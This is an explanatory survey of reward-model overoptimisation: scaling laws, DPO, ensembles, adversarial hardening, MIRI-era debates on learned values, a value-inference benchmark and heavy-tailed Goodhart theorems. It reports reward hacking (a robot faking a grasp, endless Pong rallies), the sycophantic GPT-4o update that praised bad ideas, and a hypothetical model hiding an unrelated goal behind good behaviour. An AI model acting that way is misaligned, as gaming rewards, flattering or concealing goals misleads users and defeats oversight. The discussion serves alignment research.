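Larger reward models held up better under optimisation. The coefficient b fell smoothly for both methods as parameter count grew, so researchers could predict the peak for a large proxy from experiments on smaller ones. For reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient a fitted proxies of every size.

More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000. New comparisons helped more than repeated ones. Guessing gives a penalty of 0.693 on the held-out comparisons. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.686, four passes through the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Stiennon and colleagues had found steady but slow gains with human labels, where each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points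 of accuracy and each doubling of the model's size added about 1.8.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data. Their results weakly supported this. If it is true, a developer could use ordinary test data to judge how hard to optimise, even though the damage occurs on unusual outputs.

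A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since its answers were better to begin with. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same. This suggests that the size of the model being optimised has little effect on overoptimisation, though two sizes are too few to settle the question. In the simulations of Pan and colleagues, by contrast, larger agents often exploited a faulty reward more. One possible reason is that those agents could discover new strategies, such as blocking a slip road, while the two language models were both writing short answers.

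At a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the language model's proxy score but did not improve its gold score. Its only benefit was to stop the model from drifting further from its starting point, which a developer could do just as well by ending training early. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

All these measurements show how far a proxy departs from a larger reward model, not from human judgment. The gold and proxy models shared an architecture, so they may make similar mistakes, and the experiment can't detect any mistake they share. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object would have counted as a success if the gold model had been fooled as the human viewers were. The labels were also free of noise, whereas human labelers disagree with each other in more than a quarter of summary comparisons, so real proxies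 should be worse than these.

### Training without a separate reward model

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is slow and delicate, so many developers now adjust the language model directly on people's choices. The best-known way to do this is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts from the usual objective, in which the model maximises a reward r minus a KL penalty of size c. If p is the model before training, the best possible model q satisfies

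q(y) ∝ p(y) · e^(r(y)/c), and therefore r(y) = c · log(q(y)/p(y)) + constant.

Any trained model q therefore implies a reward function, which gives a high reward to outputs that q is more likely to produce than p was. DPO puts the expression for this reward into the Bradley-Terry rule, where the constant cancels, and adjusts q until the implied rewards predict people's choices. The method still uses a proxy, which is now part of the language model.

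Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether this prevents overoptimisation. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and its judgements replaced the gold score.

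All three methods produced the familiar pattern of quality rising and then falling as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked after about a quarter of the training data, and the rest made them worse. The 1-billion-parameter models began to decline almost at once. IPO fared best, with little or no decline at the largest size. The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these curves well, but a quadratic with the same shape as their best-of-n formula fitted about equally well. The exact form of the curve is therefore less certain than the rise and fall.

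Among models of the same size, the implied reward's accuracy in predicting people's choices was unrelated to the quality of the model's summaries. This is evidence against using held-out data to judge how far a proxy can safely be optimised, at least for these methods.

Rafailov and colleagues attributed the failure to how little a set of comparisons determines about the trained model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the starting model considers them equally likely. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody sees C. The best fit requires only that A and B be equally likely. A model that gives A and B 50% each fits perfectly, but so does one that gives them 1% each and C 98%. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can move a lot of probability to answers nobody has judged. The researchers saw this happen in a small artificial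 problem with a single recorded preference.

Models tend to learn simple patterns, such as response length, when nothing in the data rules them out. Length accounted for far more of the implied reward in the smallest models than in the larger ones. Penalising length during training changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality, but it didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

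More optimisation made things worse in both studies, but larger reward models were more robust in one and larger language models were less prone to overoptimise in the other. Wang and colleagues are therefore only partly right when they treat such results in their survey as evidence that reward hacking is a structural instability that comes with scale.

### A ceiling set by the data

Gao and colleagues had found no simple law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one based on the assumption that the true scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m answers is then expected to score about σ√(2 log m) above average.

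Two things limit how many answers a system can effectively choose from. A KL budget of K nats permits a selection roughly as strong as picking the best of e^K answers. And M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which perhaps only a fraction p is relevant to any given prompt. The data contain no information about the rest. Aouad and colleagues proved that the gain in true score therefore satisfies

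gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

and that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy comes within a constant factor of this limit. The same bound holds when the labels are noisy in the way the Bradley-Terry rule assumes.

Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the ceiling very slowly. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by only 21%. The law also suggests that the KL budget, which limits how hard to optimise, should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, while a larger one allows optimisation to continue after that information is exhausted.

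To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score best-of-n reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

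The evidence that the gain levels off with more data is strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and its fit was statistically indistinguishable from the square root's for the smallest proxy, though the square root fit significantly better for the two larger ones. When the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the fits still explained around 95%. Each curve had two free constants, so the tests support the shape of the law but not the exact height of the ceiling.

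The new law does not predict that too much optimisation makes things worse. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the right-hand side is flat. Aouad and colleagues say that a larger budget risks overoptimisation, but they do not derive a fall or estimate how deep it would be. The law shows no fall because the proxy in their proof gives each answer its expected true score given the data, so an answer that appears in no comparison gets the average. The expected proxy score therefore always equals the expected true score, and optimising the proxy cannot mislead anyone. A trained neural network extrapolates on unfamiliar answers instead of returning to the average, and optimisation favours the answers for which it extrapolates too high.

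The law of Gao and colleagues therefore still describes what happens to one imperfect reward model as optimisation increases. The newer law limits how good the best point on that curve can be. In the experiments, the researchers found that point from the gold scores, which a developer who has only the proxy cannot do. They also chose or reweighted answers that the original model had already written, instead of training it further, so their tests stayed well below the level of optimisation at which Stiennon and colleagues found gibberish.

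### Ensembles and pessimism

If the harm comes from scoring unfamiliar outputs too high, one remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models from different random starting points and lower the scores of outputs on which they disagree. Suppose three models score an ordinary summary 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1, and a strange one 5.0, 0.4 and 0.9. The strange summary has the higher average, but if the system uses the lowest of the three scores, the ordinary one wins by 1.9 to 0.4.

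Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested cautious scoring with an ensemble of reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold reward model in place of human judgement. Cautious scoring improved best-of-n results by up to 70% and almost eliminated overoptimisation in that setting. It also reduced overoptimisation under reinforcement learning, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

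Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Helping or Herding?*, whose full title adds that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble helps only with errors on which its members differ. If all three models in the example had learned from the same data that longer summaries are better, each would give a bloated summary a high score, and taking the lowest score would not correct the error. Ensembles whose members had differed since their initial training on general text did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage, but their members still shared some faults. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), described below, sums up several such studies as showing that ensembles can slow reward hacking but not prevent it.

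*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give low scores to outputs it might be overrating, but warns that too much pessimism makes good policies look bad and excludes them from training. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues could also miss good policies by being too cautious.

### Asking people again

Another remedy is to collect new judgements on the optimised model's outputs, retrain the reward model and continue optimising. Christiano and colleagues recommended this in 2017, after their agent played endless rallies in Pong.

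Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If every round starts again at the beginning of the curve, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (a − b·log(d/k)) = d(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k.

The last term is the benefit of retraining. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, a single round peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.5. Covering the same distance in two rounds would give about 3.0.

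The researchers calculated this result but did not test it experimentally. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up. The predicted gain grows without limit as the rounds get shorter, which cannot be right, and the researchers expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds. Even under these assumptions, retraining does not reduce the regressional error contained in a.

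Stiennon and colleagues retrained their reward model as they went along. By the counts in their paper, nearly a quarter of the roughly 65,000 comparisons used to train the final version involved summaries optimised against the previous version. The final version also had more training data overall, so their results cannot separate the benefit of fresh outputs from that of extra labels.

### Searching for the faults first

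Developers can also look for a reward model's faults before optimising against it. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a second model to produce poor answers that the reward model scores highly, then adds these answers to the reward model's training data as examples of what to score low. Older attack methods mostly failed against modern reward models, partly because they were designed for weaker systems. The new attacks succeeded, and the retrained reward models were harder to exploit and led to better language models.

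The pessimistic reward model is also trained against an opponent, but it uses a simpler one, best-of-n selection, which finds overrated answers without any training. An opponent trained by reinforcement learning keeps changing as the reward model changes, which makes the process unstable.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), language models trained against hardened reward models tended to drift less from their starting point than those trained against ordinary ones. In one comparison, an AI judge preferred the language model trained with the strongest hardening to the original model 57.7% of the time, and preferred the original 37.3% of the time. That gain overstates the effect of hardening because it includes whatever training against an ordinary reward model would have achieved. Stronger hardening was not significantly better than medium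 hardening.

These results do not show which remedy works best, because each study used different models and measured success differently. Ensembles have the largest reported gain, but in a setting that treated the gold model's scores as correct. Retraining has the strongest theoretical support but the least empirical evidence. Adversarial training removes only the faults that the attacker finds, and a stronger optimiser may find others. More importantly, none of these methods by itself corrects errors in the human judgements.

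### An update that flattered ChatGPT's users

OpenAI had a problem of this kind with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, released on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed at pleasing them at the expense of honesty or good advice. It praised bad ideas, validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

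OpenAI gave its own explanation a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is often a useful sign that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

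In terms of U = V + X, the error in the ratings consistently favoured agreement, and training selected for it. The ratings were fresh feedback from real users, which is what retraining is supposed to supply. A larger reward model would have predicted them more accurately and so learned to reward flattery more effectively. The case is therefore closer to the robot hand than to the gibberish summaries. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no curve of quality against KL divergence, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from the ratings and how much from the rest of the update.

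OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. The trial relied on much the same kind of approval as the ratings, so it was unlikely to reveal what was wrong with them. None of the evaluations used to approve the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the results were good. The company later committed to blocking future releases over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

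## Whether language models have already learned human values (2019-2026)

Language models learn a great deal about human values from the text they are trained to predict. Some researchers think this undermines the old claim that a system with slightly wrong values would lose most of what matters. Others reply that a system can learn what people value without acting on it. The version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, for example, could probably have explained why flattery is bad for people. They also argue that a system can judge ordinary cases well without providing a score that is safe to optimise.

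### Faces with noses

In 2019 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, questioned whether even a small gap between a description of human values and the values themselves would make the future worthless. She suggested that, unless one system abruptly takes over the world, the outcome depends on how strongly AI systems' errors push events in a bad direction and how well people can push back. One commenter replied that nobody had defined the gap, and that two goals that look close to a person may be far apart in a machine's representation. A later reviewer of the debate added that fragility depends on what happens after the error, because the same flawed goal does less harm in a system that asks permission before doing anything drastic.

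Three years later, Grace made a more concrete argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom shows what happens when one component of human values drops to zero, but it shows little about the effect of small errors, which are what she would expect from a model trained on a lot of data. By the same reasoning, human faces are fragile, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet programs that learn from photographs do not leave out noses. Grace found almost no anatomically odd faces among the computer-generated ones on the website This Person Does Not Exist, although she had once seen one made of neon green goo. An adult writing down human values from memory may forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose. She guessed that in 2009 the plan for giving AI human values had seemed closer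 to writing them down.

Grace also could not think of a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. A system with a slightly different concept of justice, or one that values satisfaction a little too much relative to joy, does not sound like a disaster.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems partly support her, since they predict disaster when a proxy omits an attribute, not when one of its weights is slightly wrong. But the agent that stayed at an intermediate goal forever because of a small, recurring error is close to the example she was looking for.

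Face generators and reward models also learn from different kinds of data. A face generator learns whatever its photographs have in common, and nearly all of them show noses. A reward model learns from comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry rule uses only the difference between two scores. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, and having a nose adds w points. If both pictures in every comparison have noses, w cancels, so any value of w fits the data equally well, including zero or a negative number. Similarly, no labeler has had to choose between a varied future and a million repetitions of one good moment. Reward models usually start as language models, which contain plenty of information about noses and boredom. That makes sensible weights more likely, but the comparisons don't enforce them.

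### The most typical face and the highest-scoring one

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), was not persuaded by the faces. He asked people to wake him "when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He was worried about systems that search for whatever scores highest, and a program that draws typical faces does not search for the image that scores highest as a face.

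One commenter objected that it is easy to get a face generator's most probable face by setting its random inputs to zero, and that the result looks like an ordinary person. Another replied that the most probable item is the wrong target. The most probable essay under a statistical model of essays is a single word. Someone who wants a good essay needs one that scores highly for quality, so the scoring has to remain reliable on essays unlike any in the training data. When people have altered images purely to raise a classifier's score, the results have looked strange.

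Under a KL penalty, the best model gives each output a probability proportional to p(y) · e^(r(y)/c), where p(y) is the output's original probability, r(y) is its score and c is the strength of the penalty. Both positions fit this formula, at different values of c. When c is large, the model mostly produces outputs that were already typical, and when c is small, it produces whatever scores highest. In a hypothetical example, ordinary faces score 1, and a grotesque pattern with an original probability of one in a million scores 3. The grotesque pattern then appears about 2% of the time at c = 0.2 and more than 99% of the time at c = 0.1.

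Grace's faces are therefore good evidence about systems that stay close to their training data, but much weaker evidence about a planner that searches widely for a high score. Still, failure under search does not prove that a system hasn't learned the concept. An image optimised to excite a person's face recognition would probably look grotesque as well, even though the person knows what a face is.

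### An agent that outgrows its own concepts

Also in 2022, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that a highly capable agent could not run on a fixed, hand-written goal. His example is an agent built to make as many paperclips as possible. Its utility function, which assigns a number to every state of the world, needs an input.

If the function's input is what the agent currently sees, the agent does best by staring at paperclips, because those out of view don't count. A new sensor or a broken camera would also change the score. If the input is the agent's internal model of the world, the programmers have to know in advance how a future superintelligence will represent paperclips. Their function will also break when the agent learns something that makes it reorganise its concepts. Chess avoids both problems because its rules define what a position is and what counts as winning.

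Millidge concluded that such agents would need learned utility functions, which he thought was partly good news. If the utility function is a neural network like the rest of the agent, he expected it to generalise about as well as the agent's capabilities do. People could also correct it with new examples. If the planner exploited errors in the function, its plans would be overfitted to noise, so the agent would behave incoherently instead of pursuing a coherent alien goal. The function's accuracy would then limit how much optimisation the agent could usefully apply.

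The case against fixed goals is plausible, though Millidge said he could not prove it. Programmers might still find a way to write a rule that locates the agent's current concept of a paperclip and follows it as it changes. A function trained on the agent's old concepts also goes out of date, and Millidge accepted that it would have to keep growing with the agent's model of the world. The people providing labels for that retraining may not understand the new concepts.

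His expectation about generalisation assumes that similar networks receive similar data. A language model gets a correction for every word it mispredicts in an enormous body of text, while a reward model learns from far fewer human judgements. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstood more optimisation, which partly supports him, but the gold score still peaked and then fell.

The claim about incoherence is the weakest. It fits errors that are close to random, but many of the errors that optimisers find are systematic. The robot that put its hand in front of the camera, the car that stopped on the slip road and the chatbot that agreed with everyone all did something orderly and effective that nobody wanted. A planner with an accurate model of the world can competently carry out a plan it chose because of a mistake in the reward model. An incoherent agent could also do a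 lot of damage if it had enough power.

Millidge himself raised the most serious problem for his argument, which is that a planner acts as an adversary to a learned reward model. Finding strange situations in which the model predicts too much reward is often easier than doing the task. He said "the real question" was whether the reward model could withstand this pressure. He also described the opposite failure, in which an agent that has always done badly learns a reward model that predicts low reward for everything, and so never tries anything better. The usual remedies are to make the agent explore and to penalise it for moving too far from an earlier policy.

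His other reason for hope was that people learn their values from noisy, incomplete experience, and most turn out reasonably kind. Evolution produced this result by shaping only the genome, with no control over what a child sees. Developers can choose all of a system's training data, though the system lacks the inborn design that children start with.

### GPT-4 as a value function

After GPT-4 was released in March 2023, the two sides had a specific model to argue about. That year Matthew Barnett, who wrote often about AI forecasting, argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger should conclude that alignment was easier than they had thought.

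Barnett was writing about what MIRI called value identification, the problem of producing an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. He did not accuse MIRI's researchers of predicting that machines would never understand human values. A system that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. An explicit function is more useful because it answers when queried, and developers could in principle make another system optimise its output. GPT-4 seemed to him to be on the way to providing one, because it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. He expected later models, which would handle images as well as text, to judge outcomes about as reliably as an average person, and he offered to bet on it.

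Barnett also collected evidence that MIRI had expected this to be difficult. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it fairly realistic and explained that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett did not expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

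In terms of conditional complexity, he claims that K(values | a language model) is small. One participant in the discussion imagined a program whose goal was a single instruction to call GPT and ask it what is good. A critic replied that an instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. The comparison is a little unfair, because the stranger is slow and knows nothing about the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the system and use all the information the system has. But a short description is useful only if it describes the right thing. Given a language model, "what people value" and "what people would rate highly" are both short descriptions, and they agree on almost every example that a person has rated sensibly, but they disagree when someone has designed an outcome to look better than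 it is.

### Why beliefs and preferences might be learned differently

Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what a human would give a thumbs-up. The hard part, he said, was getting anything in particular into the system's preferences. Complexity made this worse, because a goal with many details can go wrong in many more ways than one that could be stated in a single bit.

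Bensinger argued that the difference arises because reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. A system that reasons badly about chemistry will usually reason badly about other things too, so training has many opportunities to correct the fault. But a system can be excellent at chemistry without caring at all about human welfare.

One commenter objected that developers can choose what training penalises. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, then bad conduct is penalised as much as a factual error. Bensinger's side answered that a system might want something unrelated, such as more digits of pi, and behave well because it believed this would help it get them. Training would then not select against that desire. They added that a system with half of human values is under no special pressure to acquire the rest, while the parts of reasoning ability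 tend to develop together. The commenter disagreed, arguing that a system that has learned never to lie will be penalised when it tells the truth to a Nazi hunting for fugitives, so the feedback becomes more detailed as the system improves.

The commenter is right about any mistake that people can recognise. But a model predicting the next word of a text is trained to match the word the author wrote, while a model predicting a label is trained to match what the labeler thought, so if the labeler was fooled, training reinforces the error. The system that secretly pursues digits of pi is harder to assess, because the behaviour that people scored would not distinguish it from a well-meaning one.

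Soares had a different objection. GPT-4 could work out that someone should phone for help when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but he did not think a collection of such answers would identify futures worth creating. A specification needs concepts that remain good under strong optimisation, and he doubted that ordinary people could state those concepts directly either. Careful people could point to them indirectly, as proposals such as coherent extrapolated volition try to do. He expected a worse result from pointing to a language model's idea of what people would want, because small errors in how it represents human reflection could cause large differences in the outcome.

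Barnett thought this demanded more than the earlier essays had. The user of the Outcome Pump wanted only the judgements they would have made themselves, and a system with a limited task, such as curing cancer without harming patients, needs much less than a full account of what is good. When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares said he did not expect the coming multimodal models to invent anything like coherent extrapolated volition if they were trained only on data from before 1990. He admitted that this was only a loose test of the relevant ability.

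Much of the argument arose because the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked, while MIRI more often meant what people would conclude after much more thought. Once they had separated the two meanings, both sides accepted that language models understand ordinary morality well, that developers should point to values or have systems learn them instead of writing them out, and that a good value function does not by itself make any system care about following it. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language ability so early.

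Barnett has the stronger argument about the Outcome Pump as Yudkowsky wrote it, since a device that could consult GPT-4 would have ruled out blowing up the building. But his critics are right that this does not make GPT-4's judgements safe to maximise. The overoptimisation experiments had already shown that a reward model can predict people's choices of summary nearly as well as other people do and still be unsafe to maximise.

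### Learning a value from someone's choices

A model draws on what it has read to answer a moral question, but a system acting for someone also has to infer what that person cares about from a few of their choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models attribute such choices to a value or to a superficial feature that happens to accompany it.

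They give the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options. By coincidence, all of these doctors practise family medicine. An assistant that has learned the patient's actual preference will recommend any doctor who explains things well, but one that has learned the coincidence will recommend family doctors.

The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose and then breaks them:

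1. The researchers chose 11 values, including justice, avoiding harm, loyalty to tradition and correcting past mistakes. They paired these with 20 superficial preferences, such as formal or informal forms of address, which human raters had judged to be shallow.
2. Each model read 5, 20 or 40 choices by a fictional user. In one set, the user always preferred an AI tool that avoids harm and adapts to its users to one that corrects past errors and never adapts.
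3. The model then predicted the user's next choice, with the superficial features swapped. One tool avoided harm but never adapted, and the other corrected errors and did adapt.

The score is the share of predictions that follow the value rather than the superficial feature, and guessing gives 0.5. Over 104,725 predictions by nine models, the average was 0.30.

| Model | Asked to reason first | Plain question | Told to follow the deeper value |
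|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Every model scored below chance. Larger models did no better on the whole, and in three of five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model scored higher. Reasoning before answering lowered the scores, apparently because the models kept mentioning the superficial features in their written reasoning. Results also varied by value, with models following tradition 51% of the time and universalism, a concern for everyone's welfare, 42% of the time. Keeping promises and self-improvement were among the values they followed least.

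A low score on the plain question isn't necessarily a mistake. In the user's past choices, the value and the superficial feature always occur together, so both explanations predict those choices perfectly. By Bayes' rule,

P(value | choices) / P(feature | choices) = P(value) / P(feature).

The choices do not change the odds, however many of the same kind are added, and the scores were almost identical after 5, 20 and 40 examples. Perhaps many people do choose software for its manner, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction. They describe their results as a measure of models' assumptions about such cases.

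The low scores in the last column are harder to excuse, because there the researchers removed the ambiguity by telling the models to go by the deeper value. The average still rose only to 0.33. When told which values were at stake, the models were good at recognising which option matched which value, so the difficulty seems to lie in inferring an unstated value from choices. People who knew the user's value predicted the expected choice 91% of the time, but that is an easier task than inferring the value from the tangled examples.

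Barnett's claim survives this, since the models could recognise a value once someone had named it. The results are harder to reconcile with Grace's claim. The models gave the value less weight than something trivial that accompanied it, rather than leaving it out entirely, and a learned proxy could make the same error undetected until the two favoured different choices. The benchmark is still a worst case, because the two seldom coincide so perfectly in real choices. The researchers also gave the models examples to read and did no further training, so the results are only indirect evidence about a reward model fitted to thousands of choices. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, which makes them old by current standards.

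### Preferences in place of values

Ashkinaze and colleagues based the benchmark's definition of a deep value on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires. A first-order desire is for something a person wants, such as a cigarette, while a second-order desire is about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want the cigarette. Deep values are second-order, meaning that people want to want them when they think about it. Crowdworkers sorted 70% of the full list of items into the two groups the same way the researchers had.

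Few alignment papers draw this distinction. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values. They rely heavily on preferences instead, which risks reducing complicated ideas with a cultural history to a choice between two options.

A method can work without a definition, as it did for the backflip, but the omission matters more when the method is meant to learn human values in general. If nobody has defined V, nobody can measure the error X, and high agreement with labelers starts to look like success by default. A comparison records only a person's choice, which can differ greatly from what they value, as with the smoker who wants to quit.

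Ahmed and colleagues also worry that people may lose ways to contest the values that go into a model when developers replace human annotators with synthetic data and AI judges. A model trained to agree with another model's judgements can score very well even if nobody has asked whether those judgements were right.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the philosopher John Tasioulas rejects the idea that ethics is the maximal fulfilment of preferences. He argues that there are many distinct values and that the procedures by which people reach an outcome matter as well as the outcome. A court that convicted a guilty man by tossing a coin, for example, would still have wronged him. A reward model that scores only outcomes would miss this, although one that scores whole sequences of events could in principle include it. The plurality of values he claims is a harder problem for reward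 models, because they have to put every value on one scale.

### One score for people who disagree

A single scale is also awkward when people want different things. Suppose 60 of 100 labelers prefer answer A and 40 prefer answer B. The Bradley-Terry rule scores A higher by log(60/40), or about 0.4 points. A system that maximises the score then always gives everyone A, including the 40 who prefer B.

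Counting choices can also hide how much is at stake. If A benefits each of the 60 by 1 point and harms each of the 40 by 5, it does a net harm of 140 points and still wins the comparison. Disagreement can even disappear from the scores. If three equal groups rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores for A, B and C are equal, so the reward model predicts indifference even though everyone has a definite ranking, and more data from the same people wouldn't change this.

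Developers can avoid some of this by training separate models for different groups or letting users choose, but someone must still decide whose judgement counts when one outcome affects everybody.

Grace drew a hopeful conclusion from the possibility that people would still disagree after any amount of reflection. In that case, she argued, human values are a region rather than a point, and even one person might end up in different parts of it depending on how their reflection went. A future run by an AI system with values inside that region would be no worse, from anyone's point of view, than one run by some other human. She added that a wider region of values is acceptable in practice because incentives constrain how people behave, although she expected this wider region to be smaller for more capable systems.

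Comparing a system's values with other people's sets a low standard once the system is very powerful. AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values* quotes a passage about classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. The two agree on many practical questions. Suppose each of N people has 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, so the classical total is 9N and the negative total is −N. If N is fixed, both would welcome a medicine that halves everyone's suffering. If they could choose N, the classical utilitarian would want as many people as possible and the negative utilitarian would want none.

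Grace acknowledged that a future governed by another person's values might be a huge loss by one's own, but replied that anyone who believes this should worry about more than AI. The reply is fair as a comparison between machines and people, but no person has ever had the power to carry a moral theory to its limit. Human history therefore offers little reassurance about what would happen if a system with values in the human range had that power.

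Values also change over time, so a system could learn today's values or try to predict future ones. One test of such forecasts used the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. On historical questions, language models predicted later answers about twice as well as simple extrapolation. For the 2024 survey, which took place after its training, GPT-4o predicted that attitudes would keep becoming more liberal, but they became less liberal, particularly among Republicans and young adults. Even an accurate forecast would not settle which values a system should learn, because the fact that most people will hold a view in 2050 is no reason to think it is correct.

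## The conditions under which optimising a proxy still helps (2016-2026)

Any score that developers extract from a language model will have errors, even if the model contains a lot of information about what people value. Since 2016, researchers have studied when a system can optimise such a score and still serve the true objective. The answer depends partly on how extreme the errors get, whether the largest ones fall on bad outcomes, and how far the system moves from behaviour that people have already judged.

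### Ordinary errors and extreme ones

Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances 1 and 4. By the regressional formula, an output that scores U = 10 is worth 10 × 1/(1 + 4) = 2 on average. This is less than its score but still above the average of 0, and an output that scores 20 is worth 4 on average.

The result is different if X is heavy-tailed, which formally means that

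e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

This means the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If P(X > x) = 1/x² for x of at least 1, for example, errors above 10 occur once in 100 outputs, whereas a normal error with variance 4 exceeds 10 about once in 3.5 million. The table compares the two kinds of error for the same V.

| Outputs selected | Average V with normal error | Average V with heavy-tailed error |
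|---|---|---|
| U above 2 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| U above 3 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| U above 5 | 1.16 | 0.47 |
| U above 10 | 2.09 | 0.21 |
| U above 100 | 20.0 | 0.02 |

Mild selection works about equally well whether the error is normally distributed or heavy-tailed. An output that scores 100 most likely has both unusually high quality (V) and unusually high error (X) if the error is normal, but ordinary quality and one enormous error if it is heavy-tailed.

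Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both columns. Theorem 5 covers subexponential errors, a well-behaved kind of heavy-tailed error, when the tail of V is sufficiently lighter. As the threshold rises, the average V of the selected outputs returns to the average for all outputs. Theorem 6 covers errors whose tail is thinner than every exponential. In that case, if V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected outputs grows without limit as the threshold rises. Both theorems assume that X is independent of V.

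Exponentially distributed error is the boundary case. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang) pairs it with a V distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. If the error averages 0.1, the paper's formula implies that selection raises average V from 0.5 to 0.90, after which stricter selection makes no difference. Once the proxy threshold is above 1, raising it further cuts every output's chance of passing by the same factor, so the mix of selected outputs stays the same.

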